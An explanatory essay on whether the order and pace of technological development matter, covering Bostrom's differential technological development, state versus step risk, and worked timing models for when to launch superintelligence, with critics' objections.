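# Does it matter which powerful technology comes first, and who builds it? The order of development and first-mover advantage in advanced AI

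## The claim and the terms it needs

Writers in philosophy, economics and security policy ask whether two societies that end up with the same inventions can fare differently because the inventions arrived in a different order or were first built by different people. DNA printers are a simple example. A benchtop DNA printer builds strands of DNA from a sequence that the user types in, so a biologist who owns one no longer has to order from a specialist firm. The same machine could print parts of a dangerous virus. The defence is screening software, which compares each requested sequence with a list of known hazards and blocks any match.

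Suppose good screening comes first. Manufacturers can then build the check into every printer they sell, and regulators can require it from the first sale. Now suppose cheap printers come first, by five years. Laboratories, and perhaps a few people with bad intentions, buy thousands of machines without the check. When the screening software appears, somebody has to find and refit those machines, and some owners will refuse. The world ends up with both printers and screening in either case, but if printers come first, there are also five years when anybody with a printer can make what they like, and some unscreened machines remain in use after that.

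### Three claims

People who say that it matters what comes first, and who gets there, are usually making three claims at once.

One claim is about the order of arrival, the sequence in which technologies become usable. According to this claim, changing the order changes how much harm people suffer, even if people end up with the same technologies. The DNA printers are an example.

Another concerns the first mover, the group that first obtains a technology in working form. A company that fits screening to the first cheap printer may set a pattern that its rivals follow. A government with a secret weapons programme would use the same machine very differently, and would have it alone for the length of its lead, which is the time or capability that separates the first mover from its nearest follower. (At the extreme a lead might become permanent; Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work shaped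 this debate, speaks of a "decisive strategic advantage", enough for complete world domination.)

The remaining claim is that the order in which technologies arrive and who builds them first can affect the long-run outcome more than the overall pace does. Overall pace here means the speed of technological progress as a whole, with the order unchanged.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. They might care strongly that screening comes before printers but not care which company sells the first printer, because they expect every competitor to copy it within a year. Someone else may agree that order and first movers both matter but still think pace matters most, because faster progress brings cures to people who would otherwise die waiting.

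That last disagreement is partly about values, and Bostrom has written on both sides of it. In chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he reasoned mainly from what he called the impersonal perspective, which counts everybody equally whenever they live, including people whose existence depends on how events turn out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took the person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of people who already exist. From that perspective, delay looks harmful: he estimated that disease, ageing and other tragedies cause 170,000 deaths a day, many of which very advanced AI might prevent. From the impersonal perspective, the same delay can be worth accepting if it makes a very long future more secure. Whether pace matters less than order therefore depends on whose interests count as well as on the evidence.

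### Bostrom's proposal

Inventors and governments thought about defences long before anyone had a term for developing them first. The usual term comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential. He started from the view that nobody could fully enforce a ban on a commercially attractive technology in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. He gave ozone-destroying chemicals as a case where imperfect enforcement may be enough. With tiny machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, however, a single breach could wipe out humanity.

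He added that people can influence how fast various technologies develop and, potentially, in what order. He used the term differential technological development for a policy of slowing the "implementation of dangerous technologies" and speeding up that of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. A protective technology is one that reduces the harm another technology can do.

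For example, in biology Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them. In nanotechnology, the building of machines to atomic precision, he wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities became available to many independent powers, because a secret that many share is extremely hard to contain. He was comparing the arrival of the defence with the spread of the weapon, so his condition could still be met if one laboratory had the weapon a little before anyone had the defence.

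The first mover appears in the same passage. Bostrom classed developments as neutral for security if they help attack and defence equally, but made an exception for those in the hands of countries "we identify as responsible". He counted these as an advantage because they add to those countries' technological superiority over potential enemies. The exception depends on who "we" are, since any government can regard itself as the responsible one, and so can its rivals.

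The version in *Superintelligence* differs in small but useful ways. Bostrom now wrote about slowing and speeding the *development* of technologies, where in 2002 he had written about their *implementation*. The two differ because a society may know how to build a cheap DNA printer and still hold off selling one. He also tied the principle to existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe on the scale his 2002 survey dealt with, and counted technologies that protect against natural hazards among those worth speeding up. And he proposed judging a policy by how much of an advantage it gives desired forms of development over undesired ones. By that test, funding that brings screening forward by three years is equivalent to a rule that delays printers by three years, because each moves screening three years earlier relative to printers.

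This assumes that somebody can tell the dangerous technologies from the protective ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, found that well-informed people often disagree about this, though he allowed that some cases are reasonably clear, such as flame-retardant building materials and safety engineering for aircraft. A shield against long-range missiles is harder to classify. It protects the population beneath it, but it also makes a first strike more tempting to the country that owns it by weakening the enemy's retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who has already immunised his own side.

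Some items on Bostrom's own list have held up less well than others. In 2002 he recommended vigorously pursuing surveillance technology and considered superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, especially worth promoting, partly because it could help control nanotechnology. Nielsen expected surveillance to increase risk by default. He also suspected that few people today would see work on superintelligence as an example of Bostrom's policy, though he thought it at least plausible that such systems might prove essential to it. Nielsen wanted independent evaluators to revisit each classification regularly. Whether a missile shield protects or threatens also depends a good deal on who holds it, so the claim about order is harder to separate from the claim about first movers in practice than in theory.

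Later writers extended the idea beyond technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress", which also covers, for example, solving certain philosophical problems before anyone builds a very capable AI. In a post for Convergence Analysis, Michael Aird suggested dropping the word "intellectual" to include political changes such as, perhaps, the spread of democracy. Bostrom's own term covers only technology in the ordinary sense. It includes screening software but not a law requiring manufacturers to install it, although the software may do little good without the law.

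### If everything possible gets built anyway

When a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a dangerous line of research, scientists are likely to object that the cut is futile because someone else will build the technology if it is feasible. Bostrom remarked in *Superintelligence* that almost nobody raises this objection when a policymaker proposes to *increase* funding, although it applies just as well, since researchers abroad would do the work anyway and the public need not pay for it.

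He offered two explanations for the double standard. Scientists may be biased in favour of research, or the reasoning may be sound from the viewpoint of a single nation. Suppose that a technology brings a small benefit B to the country that invents it and a larger total harm H to the world. If other countries will build it regardless, a country bears its share of H whether or not it builds, but gets B only if it does. Even a largely altruistic government could then choose to build. The argument holds only if H will occur in full whatever this one country does.

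The futility objection draws on a more careful idea that Bostrom was willing to grant. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) called it the technological completion conjecture: if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture covers capabilities, such as powered flight, but does not predict particular devices, such as the airship. Bostrom reasoned that a neglected capability will eventually come within reach by some indirect route, or else instruments and general understanding will improve until even a tiny effort is enough to produce it.

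The conjecture could be wrong. Bostrom pointed out that some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. People might also never develop a technology that was within their reach, even if research in general continued. He thought a reader could find the underlying idea plausible without believing it is strictly true.

Even if the conjecture is true, it does not make steering futile, for two reasons. First, it applies only if research continues, and research could cease, most obviously because of a catastrophe. Second, and more important here, it concerns what people will *eventually* be able to do, not when. Applied to the opening case, it implies that DNA printers and good screening will both exist one day, but not which will come first, who will own the first printer or whether any law will be ready for it. Bostrom held that, besides whether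 a technology is developed, it matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context", and that funding and other policies can affect each of these. He also noted that obtaining a capability does not settle how people will use it, or whether they will use it at all.

The conjecture is easily confused with the objection. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum compiled from earlier writings, uses the conjecture's name for the futility argument. It then correctly calls Bostrom's principle compatible with plausible forms of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed course. That leaves steering logically possible, but whether anyone can steer in practice is a historical question. If the conjecture holds and research continues, opponents of a capability can at most delay it, and the value of the delay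 depends on what happens in the meantime.

### State risk and step risk

The value of a delay depends on whether the danger is a state risk or a step risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A step risk, which some writers call a transition risk, arises once, during a transition such as the launch of a new technology.

In Bostrom's 2026 paper, a heart patient faces both a state risk and a step risk. Leaving severe coronary disease untreated is a state risk, because the chance of dying on any particular day is small but accumulates over time. At an illustrative constant risk of 1 per cent a month, the chance of death is about 11 per cent over one year and 21 per cent over two. For the patient in the paper, the daily risk also rises gradually. Bypass surgery is a step risk. The chance of dying during the operation is far higher than on an ordinary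 day, but a patient who survives it no longer faces that danger. The risk depends much more on the surgeon and the preparation than on how long the operation takes. *Superintelligence* makes the same point by noting that running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the risk.

Natural hazards are mostly state risks. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The entry credits the distinction to *Superintelligence*, while noting a few earlier mentions, and names AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. A state risk gives some reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. A step risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, because the better choice depends on whether people would use the extra time to prepare.

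Real cases are seldom purely state risks or step risks. The period when printers exist without screening is a state risk, so shortening it from five years to two reduces the exposure. The arrival of superintelligence looks like a step risk only if it happens at a fairly definite moment. Bostrom cautioned that there may be no such moment, only a long series of improvements and deployments, though he expected the comparison with surgery to still hold.

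### Three meanings of "slower"

Aird's post *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates three things that a call to slow a technology down can mean. Someone who wants a major advance in synthetic biology to come in 50 years rather than 5 may want another development to come first, may want the advance to arrive in many small steps instead of a few large jumps, or may simply want it later. A reader of the post gave an example of each from biotechnology. The example of order was DNA printers, which should wait for screening. The example of gradual arrival was gene drives, genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population, because researchers would want time to watch how they behave in practice. The example of a later date was editing human embryos in ways that descendants inherit, because society may want years to work out its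 norms.

These wishes call for different measures. If order is what counts, the date matters only insofar as it affects the order. If screening is as likely to precede printers that arrive in 5 years as printers that arrive in 50, the extra 45 years do nothing for the order, and spending money on screening would do more than a general slowdown. Someone who cares about gradual arrival wants early warnings, and time to work on safeguards once it is fairly clear what the technology will look like. Delay may even make the arrival more sudden, because if progress in AI software stalls while computer hardware keeps improving, a large stock of powerful machines will be ready to run the eventual software breakthrough.

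Delaying a technology gives people time to develop laws, norms and protections that no one has yet thought of. Aird judged this kind of protection less targeted than putting specific technologies in a better order, but also less brittle, because it does not depend on having picked the right ones. The meanings also overlap, because a technology that arrives gradually is more likely to reach its dangerous stage after the defences exist. Whether a slowdown changes the order depends on how much of the world slows down. Slowing everything equally lowers the overall pace without changing the order, while slowing one technology changes the order only if another overtakes it.

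AI raises the stakes because it may speed up the invention of everything else. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the discoveries of 1925 to 2025, including penicillin and the atomic bomb, all arrive within a decade. The leading AI developers are also openly competing to build advanced AI first.

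## What changes when all progress speeds up or slows down

If AI sped up every kind of research equally, it would make little difference to the long run, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued in *How useful is “Progress”?*, because people would reach the same destination sooner. This may seem surprising, given how much vaccines and rising incomes have helped people over the past century.

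A year later Christiano illustrated the point by imagining that the world of 1800 was replaced with the world of 1900. People living through the calendar years 1800 to 1900 would be much better off, but afterwards the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. He expected material progress to level off long before humanity ends. Even at 1 per cent of its present rate, growth could not last for 1 per cent of the sun's remaining life, because every atom in the galaxy would then have to be worth about 10^140 times as much as modern society. People living after progress levels off would gain almost nothing from its having happened sooner. He also thought that humans create almost every problem that could permanently ruin the future, so faster progress brings those problems forward at nearly the same rate as the means of coping with them.

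He still thought the usual case for progress held for people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. But he valued people in the far future nearly as much as people today, so he judged differential intellectual progress (gains in some fields relative to others) to be about ten times as important as intellectual progress overall. The figure is a considered guess with no calculation behind it, and he admitted some hesitation because so few people shared his view.

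One reader objected that the timing of asteroids and supervolcanoes doesn't depend on human progress, so a more advanced civilisation would be better prepared when they come. Christiano put such outside threats at less than 0.01 per cent a year. The reader correctly answered that 0.01 per cent a year adds up to about 10 per cent over a thousand years. But the natural risk of extinction is probably much smaller. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.1 per cent over a thousand years.

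### If the end moves too

An early start is unimportant if progress eventually levels off, but it can do harm if humanity's future has an end. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagined a burst of progress that permanently puts everything, from science and the economy to moral norms, a year ahead of where it would have been. Whether people gain depends on whether the burst also changes the date when humanity ends.

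A made-up example shows why. Suppose that quality of life is 10 this year and rises by one each year, and that humanity has five years left. The total is 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 = 60. Now advance progress by a year, so that quality of life starts at 11. If humanity ends on a fixed calendar date, the total rises to 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 + 15 = 65. But if the end comes from a discovery that reliably destroys humanity soon after somebody makes it, the end also comes a year earlier, and the total falls to 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 = 50. People have lost the year worth 10 without gaining another at the end. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

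The sun burning out or an asteroid strike would end humanity on a date that doesn't depend on the pace of progress. Nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow decay into bureaucracy would all tend to come sooner if progress sped up. Ord does not say which kind of end is likelier, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress, let alone for standing still. He objects that hardly anyone asks whether faster progress would bring the end closer. Historians can show in great detail that progress has improved people's lives, but their evidence would look the same whether or not it had also brought the end closer. Economists often avoid the question by assuming an infinite future, in which there is always further progress to reach and no end to bring closer.

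### Getting through a dangerous period faster

In Ord's second case, the catastrophe happens when progress reaches a certain point, however fast people get there. Faster progress does help with state risks, because people spend less time exposed to them. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central argument for growth.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology. If technology rises at speed v, each unit of progress takes 1/v years and adds δ/v to the total risk. Doubling the speed over some stretch therefore halves the risk from that stretch. This holds even if the yearly risk rises with technology, so people living through an acceleration may see the yearly risk grow even as the total risk falls. Stagnation is the worst choice in this model. At a constant yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, humanity has about a 37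 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and that chance keeps falling towards zero after that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might well drop, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

Faster progress improves humanity's odds of survival only if the world eventually becomes safe enough, and history gives little reason to assume that it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk then rises at first and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a curve economists have used for pollution. Risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving in the long run only if the value of extra consumption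 drops steeply as people grow richer.

In their worked example, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent today and peaks some 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology, far more than any policy could deliver, raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to make the graph readable, so the result is not a forecast. On these numbers, though, Christiano was roughly right that the overall pace matters little in the long run, even though speed helps.

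The result can also reverse, because it assumes that everything relevant to risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast risky technology grows. If the technology grows slowly enough, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows faster than a certain rate and safety measures don't speed up too, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. The faster growth does harm here by changing the order in which risky technology and safety measures arrive.

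The Kuznets curve depends on someone being able to choose safety on everyone's behalf. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that it could fail if people are unable to coordinate, or if the values of a very powerful AI become fixed before anyone recognises the danger. In either case, the world could become richer without becoming safer.

Developing new technologies may also carry step risks. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running them all sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. But if doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the yearly risk, faster growth raises the total, according to a passage from a later version of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). There is then a safest growth rate, which is above zero as long as any state risk exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded in their December version that this rate "may easily be high".

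Whether faster science is worth the risk depends on dangers that forecasters estimate very differently. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2024) weighed the benefits of faster science against the chance that it helps people to engineer pandemics. Leaving aside the end of civilisation, he found that the benefits outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to yearly mortality, and the forecasts he used were well below that. Once he included extinction, the result depended on whose forecasts he used. They came from a tournament in which subject experts debated with superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term predictions. The experts' estimates of yearly extinction risk were about 140 times the superforecasters'. On the experts' figures, in one version of his model, anybody who values the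 long-run future at more than a hundred years of present welfare should not want faster science. On the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leaned towards, only somebody who places a very high value on the future should reach the same conclusion.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

So far the choice has been how fast all technology should progress. Damon Binder's 2021 timing model covers only the choice of when to launch a superintelligent system. Until the launch, other dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war threaten humanity at a rate of h a year. The launch itself ends in catastrophe with probability p, which falls at a rate of r a year as safety research advances. A successful launch permanently removes the other dangers. Binder looked for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving.

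To succeed at time t, humanity has to last until then, with probability e^(−ht), and the launch has to go well, with probability 1 − p:

chance of success = e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

Now consider waiting a little longer. Per year of waiting, safety research lowers the launch risk by r × p. The cost is the chance h that some other catastrophe strikes first, which matters only in the cases where the launch would have worked, so it comes to h × (1 − p). Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the cost. The best moment to launch is when they are equal:

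r × p = h × (1 − p), and therefore p = h/(h + r)

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at a rate of 10 per cent a year. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the inputs. If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, people should wait about 30 years, until the launch risk is about 1 per cent, which raises the chance of success from 80 per cent to 96 per cent. If the hazard is 1 per cent a year, they should launch after about 8 years, when the launch risk reaches 9 per cent, and the wait raises the chance of success only to 84 per cent. Waiting 30 years at this higher hazard would lower the chance of success to 73 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for launching immediately.

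Two people who agree about how dangerous superintelligence is can therefore differ by decades on when to build it, because they disagree about how dangerous everything else is. They may also disagree about whose risk of destruction counts. A government that fears its own destruction faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole, so by the same formula it will accept a riskier launch.

### Counting only people alive today

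Most people alive today will die of ordinary causes rather than a global catastrophe, and Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing focuses on those deaths. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have on average 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that launching kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any p below 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on how long people would live. If superintelligence gave them only 20 extra years, it would fall to 33 per cent.

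Bostrom next allows for delay, since the choice is not limited to now or never. His model is almost the same as Binder's but has a much larger hazard. An average of 40 years left corresponds to a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, and everyone who dies before the launch misses what comes after it. Putting h = 2.5 per cent into the earlier example gives a threshold of 2.5/(2.5 + 10), or 20 per cent. This equals the starting risk, so the best wait shrinks from 30 years to nothing. Bostrom's own figure is slightly longer, at 8.1 months, because he treats 10 per cent as the drop in risk over a full year, and because people would still die occasionally after a successful launch.

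Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. If 2.5 per cent of people die each year, more than half of those alive today would die during the 30-year wait that gives humanity its best chance.

These are some of the delays that Bostrom calculated, counting every year of life equally:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
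|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal delay is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very fast, a short wait captures most of the benefit, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying. The result in the top row is hard to accept at face value, since it implies that launching immediately is best even with a 50% chance that everybody dies.

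The results depend somewhat on what people value. In the 20 per cent example, valuing later years less, at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, lengthens the wait from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait disappears. If people also have a moderate dislike of gambling with their lives, the wait is 1.1 years. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom reasons that giving extra weight to the worst off would mean launching sooner.

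Bostrom's practical advice comes from a later model that splits the time before launch into two phases. In the first, the system does not yet exist and safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. In the second, it exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities to help them, so Bostrom expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for perhaps a year, and slower progress after that. Extra time therefore improves safety most early in the second phase. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to pause at that point for some months or a few years, and in some it is worth hurrying through the first phase to reach it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on his guess about when safety research goes fastest, and on a developer being willing to delay the launch of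 a finished system.

Bostrom also considers tests that reveal how dangerous the system is. With such tests, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing is better than fixing a launch date in advance, provided that the people in charge will act on the results.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Bostrom's critics mostly accept his arithmetic but dispute what goes into it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström was alarmed that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people care about the far future, had left future people out. He also objected that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. Häggström suggested that ordinary people would balk at even a 1 per cent risk of human extinction in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent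 before anyone launched superintelligence, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

The surgery comparison makes that omission easy to miss. A heart patient decides for himself and risks only his own life, whereas a few developers or officials would decide about advanced AI for everyone, including people who would refuse the risk.

Commenters on Bostrom's post at LessWrong, an online forum, made related points. One argued that the moral assumption determines the result, because if only existing people count, and only AI can give them immensely long lives, they should obviously gamble a great deal on AI. Another pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. A small group might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, but the model leaves this out and includes only ordinary life, very long life and death. A third asked why Bostrom had not given other routes to longer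 life, such as advances in biotechnology, their own probabilities in the main analysis. He had examined a sharp drop in mortality only as a variation.

The last objection could change the numbers a good deal. Bostrom thinks a launch 50 years from now might make sense if people were confident that medicine would soon cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent. In reply to a commenter, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but noted that it has been slow so far.

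Counting only life-years also ignores whether humanity continues. Bostrom notes that p can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97 per cent chance that everybody dies then scores the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, but only the second is sure to leave survivors who can have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even a little about whether humanity continues has a reason to treat the two differently.

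Bostrom acknowledged much of this. In a note above the online version, he wrote that he had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective too, but left it out to keep the text from getting too long and might never get to it. He also left out what he calls arcane considerations, including whether digital minds matter morally. Replying to commenters, he said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics, worth working through separately, as his older papers did with the impersonal view. He also says in the paper that he is not advocating any particular policy. Häggström found this too convenient, because Bostrom can point to the disclaimer when criticised while policymakers remember the slogan. That is a fair worry about how people will use the paper, but it does not show a mistake in it. The tables consider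 only the person-affecting stance, so a reader who also cares about later generations should expect the best wait to be longer than they show.

### What happens during the delay

In both Binder's and Bostrom's models, safety research continues while the launch is delayed, which changes the order by putting more safety work before the launch. A uniform slowdown would not change the order, because it would slow safety research too. In the earlier example, with a 20 per cent launch risk, r = 10 per cent and a background hazard of 1 per cent, suppose the launch is delayed by ten years. If safety research continues at full speed, the chance of success rises from 80 per cent to about 84 per cent. If everything slows equally, so that the extra ten years bring no extra safety work, the chance falls to about 72 per cent.

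The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this choice for an AI company. Moving more slowly through the same advances adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, so any gain has to come from safety research. Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive that research is. One scenario uses the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, which put the risk of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development runs at full speed. On those judgements, if a company devoted all its computing power to safety, the danger at a given level of capability would halve every 2.9 months, faster than in the bottom row of Bostrom's table. The company could then follow its original development path with a smaller share of its growing computing power and keep the rest on safety. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to work, the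 risk would fall to 8 per cent, and customers would lose about 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise get over five years. If the research were much less productive, reaching the same level of safety could take years of delay.

Others doubt that people learn much about safety while development is stopped. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. If AI is similar, r falls when development halts, and a pause leads to deaths for little gain. The comparison is weaker for the launch in Binder's model, because a failure there leaves nobody to fix it.

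The same writer would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because by the writer's estimate nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. (Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 620 million over a decade.) Under Binder's condition, with a 20 per cent launch risk and a death rate of 2.5 per cent, a year of waiting has to cut the risk by about two points to be worth it for people alive today. Both of the writer's choices fit this condition, since the one-year delay cuts the risk by ten points and the ten-year delay cuts it by only a tenth of a point per year.

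People who value only the lives of people alive today also have reason to fund faster safety research, whatever they think about delay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI was worthwhile in most of the scenarios he examined, even when he placed no value on future generations.

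## How the order of arrival changes the outcome

Changing the order in which technologies arrive can shorten the time that people live with a danger before they have a defence. Funding safety research, for example, brings the defence forward without changing when the danger arrives. A different order can also make the next technology safer or riskier. Where several designs compete to do the same job, the first to arrive may remain the standard for decades, even if a later one is better.

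### Years without a defence

Suppose that a new weapon becomes usable in year 10 and a defence against it in year 15. In each of the five years between, there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody causes a disaster with the weapon. People get through one such year with probability 0.98 and through all five with probability 0.98^5, or about 0.904, so the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. Moving the dates has these effects:

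| Change | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 10 | year 15 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Both a year earlier | year 9 | year 14 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Whole schedule shortened by a fifth | year 8 | year 12 | 4 | 7.8% |
| Defence alone a year earlier | year 10 | year 14 | 4 | 7.8% |
| Defence alone three years earlier | year 10 | year 12 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Defence first | year 10 | year 9 | 0 | 0% |

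Moving both dates a year earlier does not help, because people are still exposed for five years. Speeding up all research does help because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued, people get through the dangerous period sooner. But all research would have to go 25 per cent faster to shorten the exposure by a year, which one programme can do by delivering the defence a year early. However fast research goes, people will be exposed for some time if the weapon comes first.

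The example assumes that the defence works everywhere on the day it arrives. Bostrom was more careful in 2002, in a passage that *Differential technological development* quotes. He described a "period of vulnerability" that runs from the development of dangerous self-copying machines to the *deployment* of adequate defences. If engineers invent the defence in year 9 but need until year 13 to install it, people still face three years of exposure and a risk of 5.9 per cent. (Cryptographers want to replace today's codes well before anyone has a quantum computer that can break them for the same reason.)

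It also assumes that the defence is perfect. Suppose it stops only three attacks in four, so that a risk of 0.5 per cent a year remains. Having it from the start would cut the risk over the five years from 9.6 per cent to 2.5 per cent. But the remaining risk adds up to about 22 per cent over the next fifty years, whichever technology came first, so a better defence could be worth more than an earlier one.

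The risk is also likely to vary from year to year. One cautious government may hold the weapon at first, and twenty groups a few years later. If the yearly risk climbs from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and then 4 per cent, the five-year total is about 9.7 per cent, nearly the same as with a constant risk of 2 per cent a year. But developing the defence a year earlier cuts the total to 5.9 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent under the constant risk, because it removes the most dangerous year.

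The yearly risk may also depend on the pace, because a shorter schedule leaves governments less time to write rules and train inspectors. If that raises the yearly risk from 2 to 2.5 per cent, four years of exposure carry the same 9.6 per cent total risk as the original five, so the shorter schedule no longer reduces the total.

Finally, the defence has to be something people can build before the weapon exists. Protective clothing and air filters meet this condition because they work against many germs. A vaccine is much harder to make in advance, since researchers usually need to know the virus first. If a defence can only be developed from the weapon, it can't come first. Slowing the research may make sense before such a weapon arrives, but slowing it afterwards leaves people without a defence for longer.

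### Which dangerous technology should come first

Some technologies are both dangerous and protective. Bostrom's main example is superintelligence, which could destroy humanity but could also help people manage other inventions. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he compared it with advanced nanotechnology, which he feared people would use in war or terrorism. He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to take that risk whatever else they do. A superintelligence that turned out well could then reduce or remove the danger from nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. People who get superintelligence first may therefore face one great danger instead of two.

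Let s be the chance that the arrival of superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and n the chance that nanotechnology does if people have to manage it alone. The chances of survival are:

superintelligence first: 1 − s

nanotechnology first: (1 − n) × (1 − s)

Suppose superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity and nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the risk from nanotechnology, humanity survives with probability 80 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the probability falls to 72 per cent. With the risk from superintelligence at 60 per cent, the figures are 40 and 36 per cent. The argument holds even if superintelligence is by far the more dangerous of the two, because anyone who survives nanotechnology still has to face superintelligence. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that people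 should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

By the time he wrote *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom was less sure that superintelligence should come first. He still thought that it would reduce the risks of nanotechnology and not the other way round, and he added synthetic biology, climate engineering and tools of social control to the dangers it might help with. But he pointed out that the argument uses the same value for s, the risk from superintelligence, whenever superintelligence arrives. If s falls over time, it may be better for nanotechnology to come first. When n, the risk from nanotechnology, is 10 per cent, that order is better if the extra time cuts s from 20 per cent to below about 11 per cent. If s starts at 60 per cent, it has to fall only to about 55 per cent. So people who are most afraid of superintelligence have the least reason to rush it as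 protection against something else.

Bostrom had several reasons to expect s to fall. Researchers had only recently recognised the control problem (how to ensure that a superintelligence does what people intend), and most of the best ideas about it were at most about ten years old. Institutions might also improve, countries might become less violent and cooperate more closely, more people might be well fed and well educated, and humanity would have another century of mistakes to learn from. He left readers to decide how much to expect from these trends. Some of them could also do harm. Better lie detection, for example, would help governments verify treaties but would also help a dictator find his opponents.

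He also considered making people cleverer first, for example through genetic selection. Cleverer researchers would speed up both AI and safety work, so the effect on the order isn't obvious. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, thought safety would probably gain more. He reasoned that people might build a superintelligence by trial and error, but that controlling it may take foresight and mathematics, because a failed attempt could leave no chance to try again.

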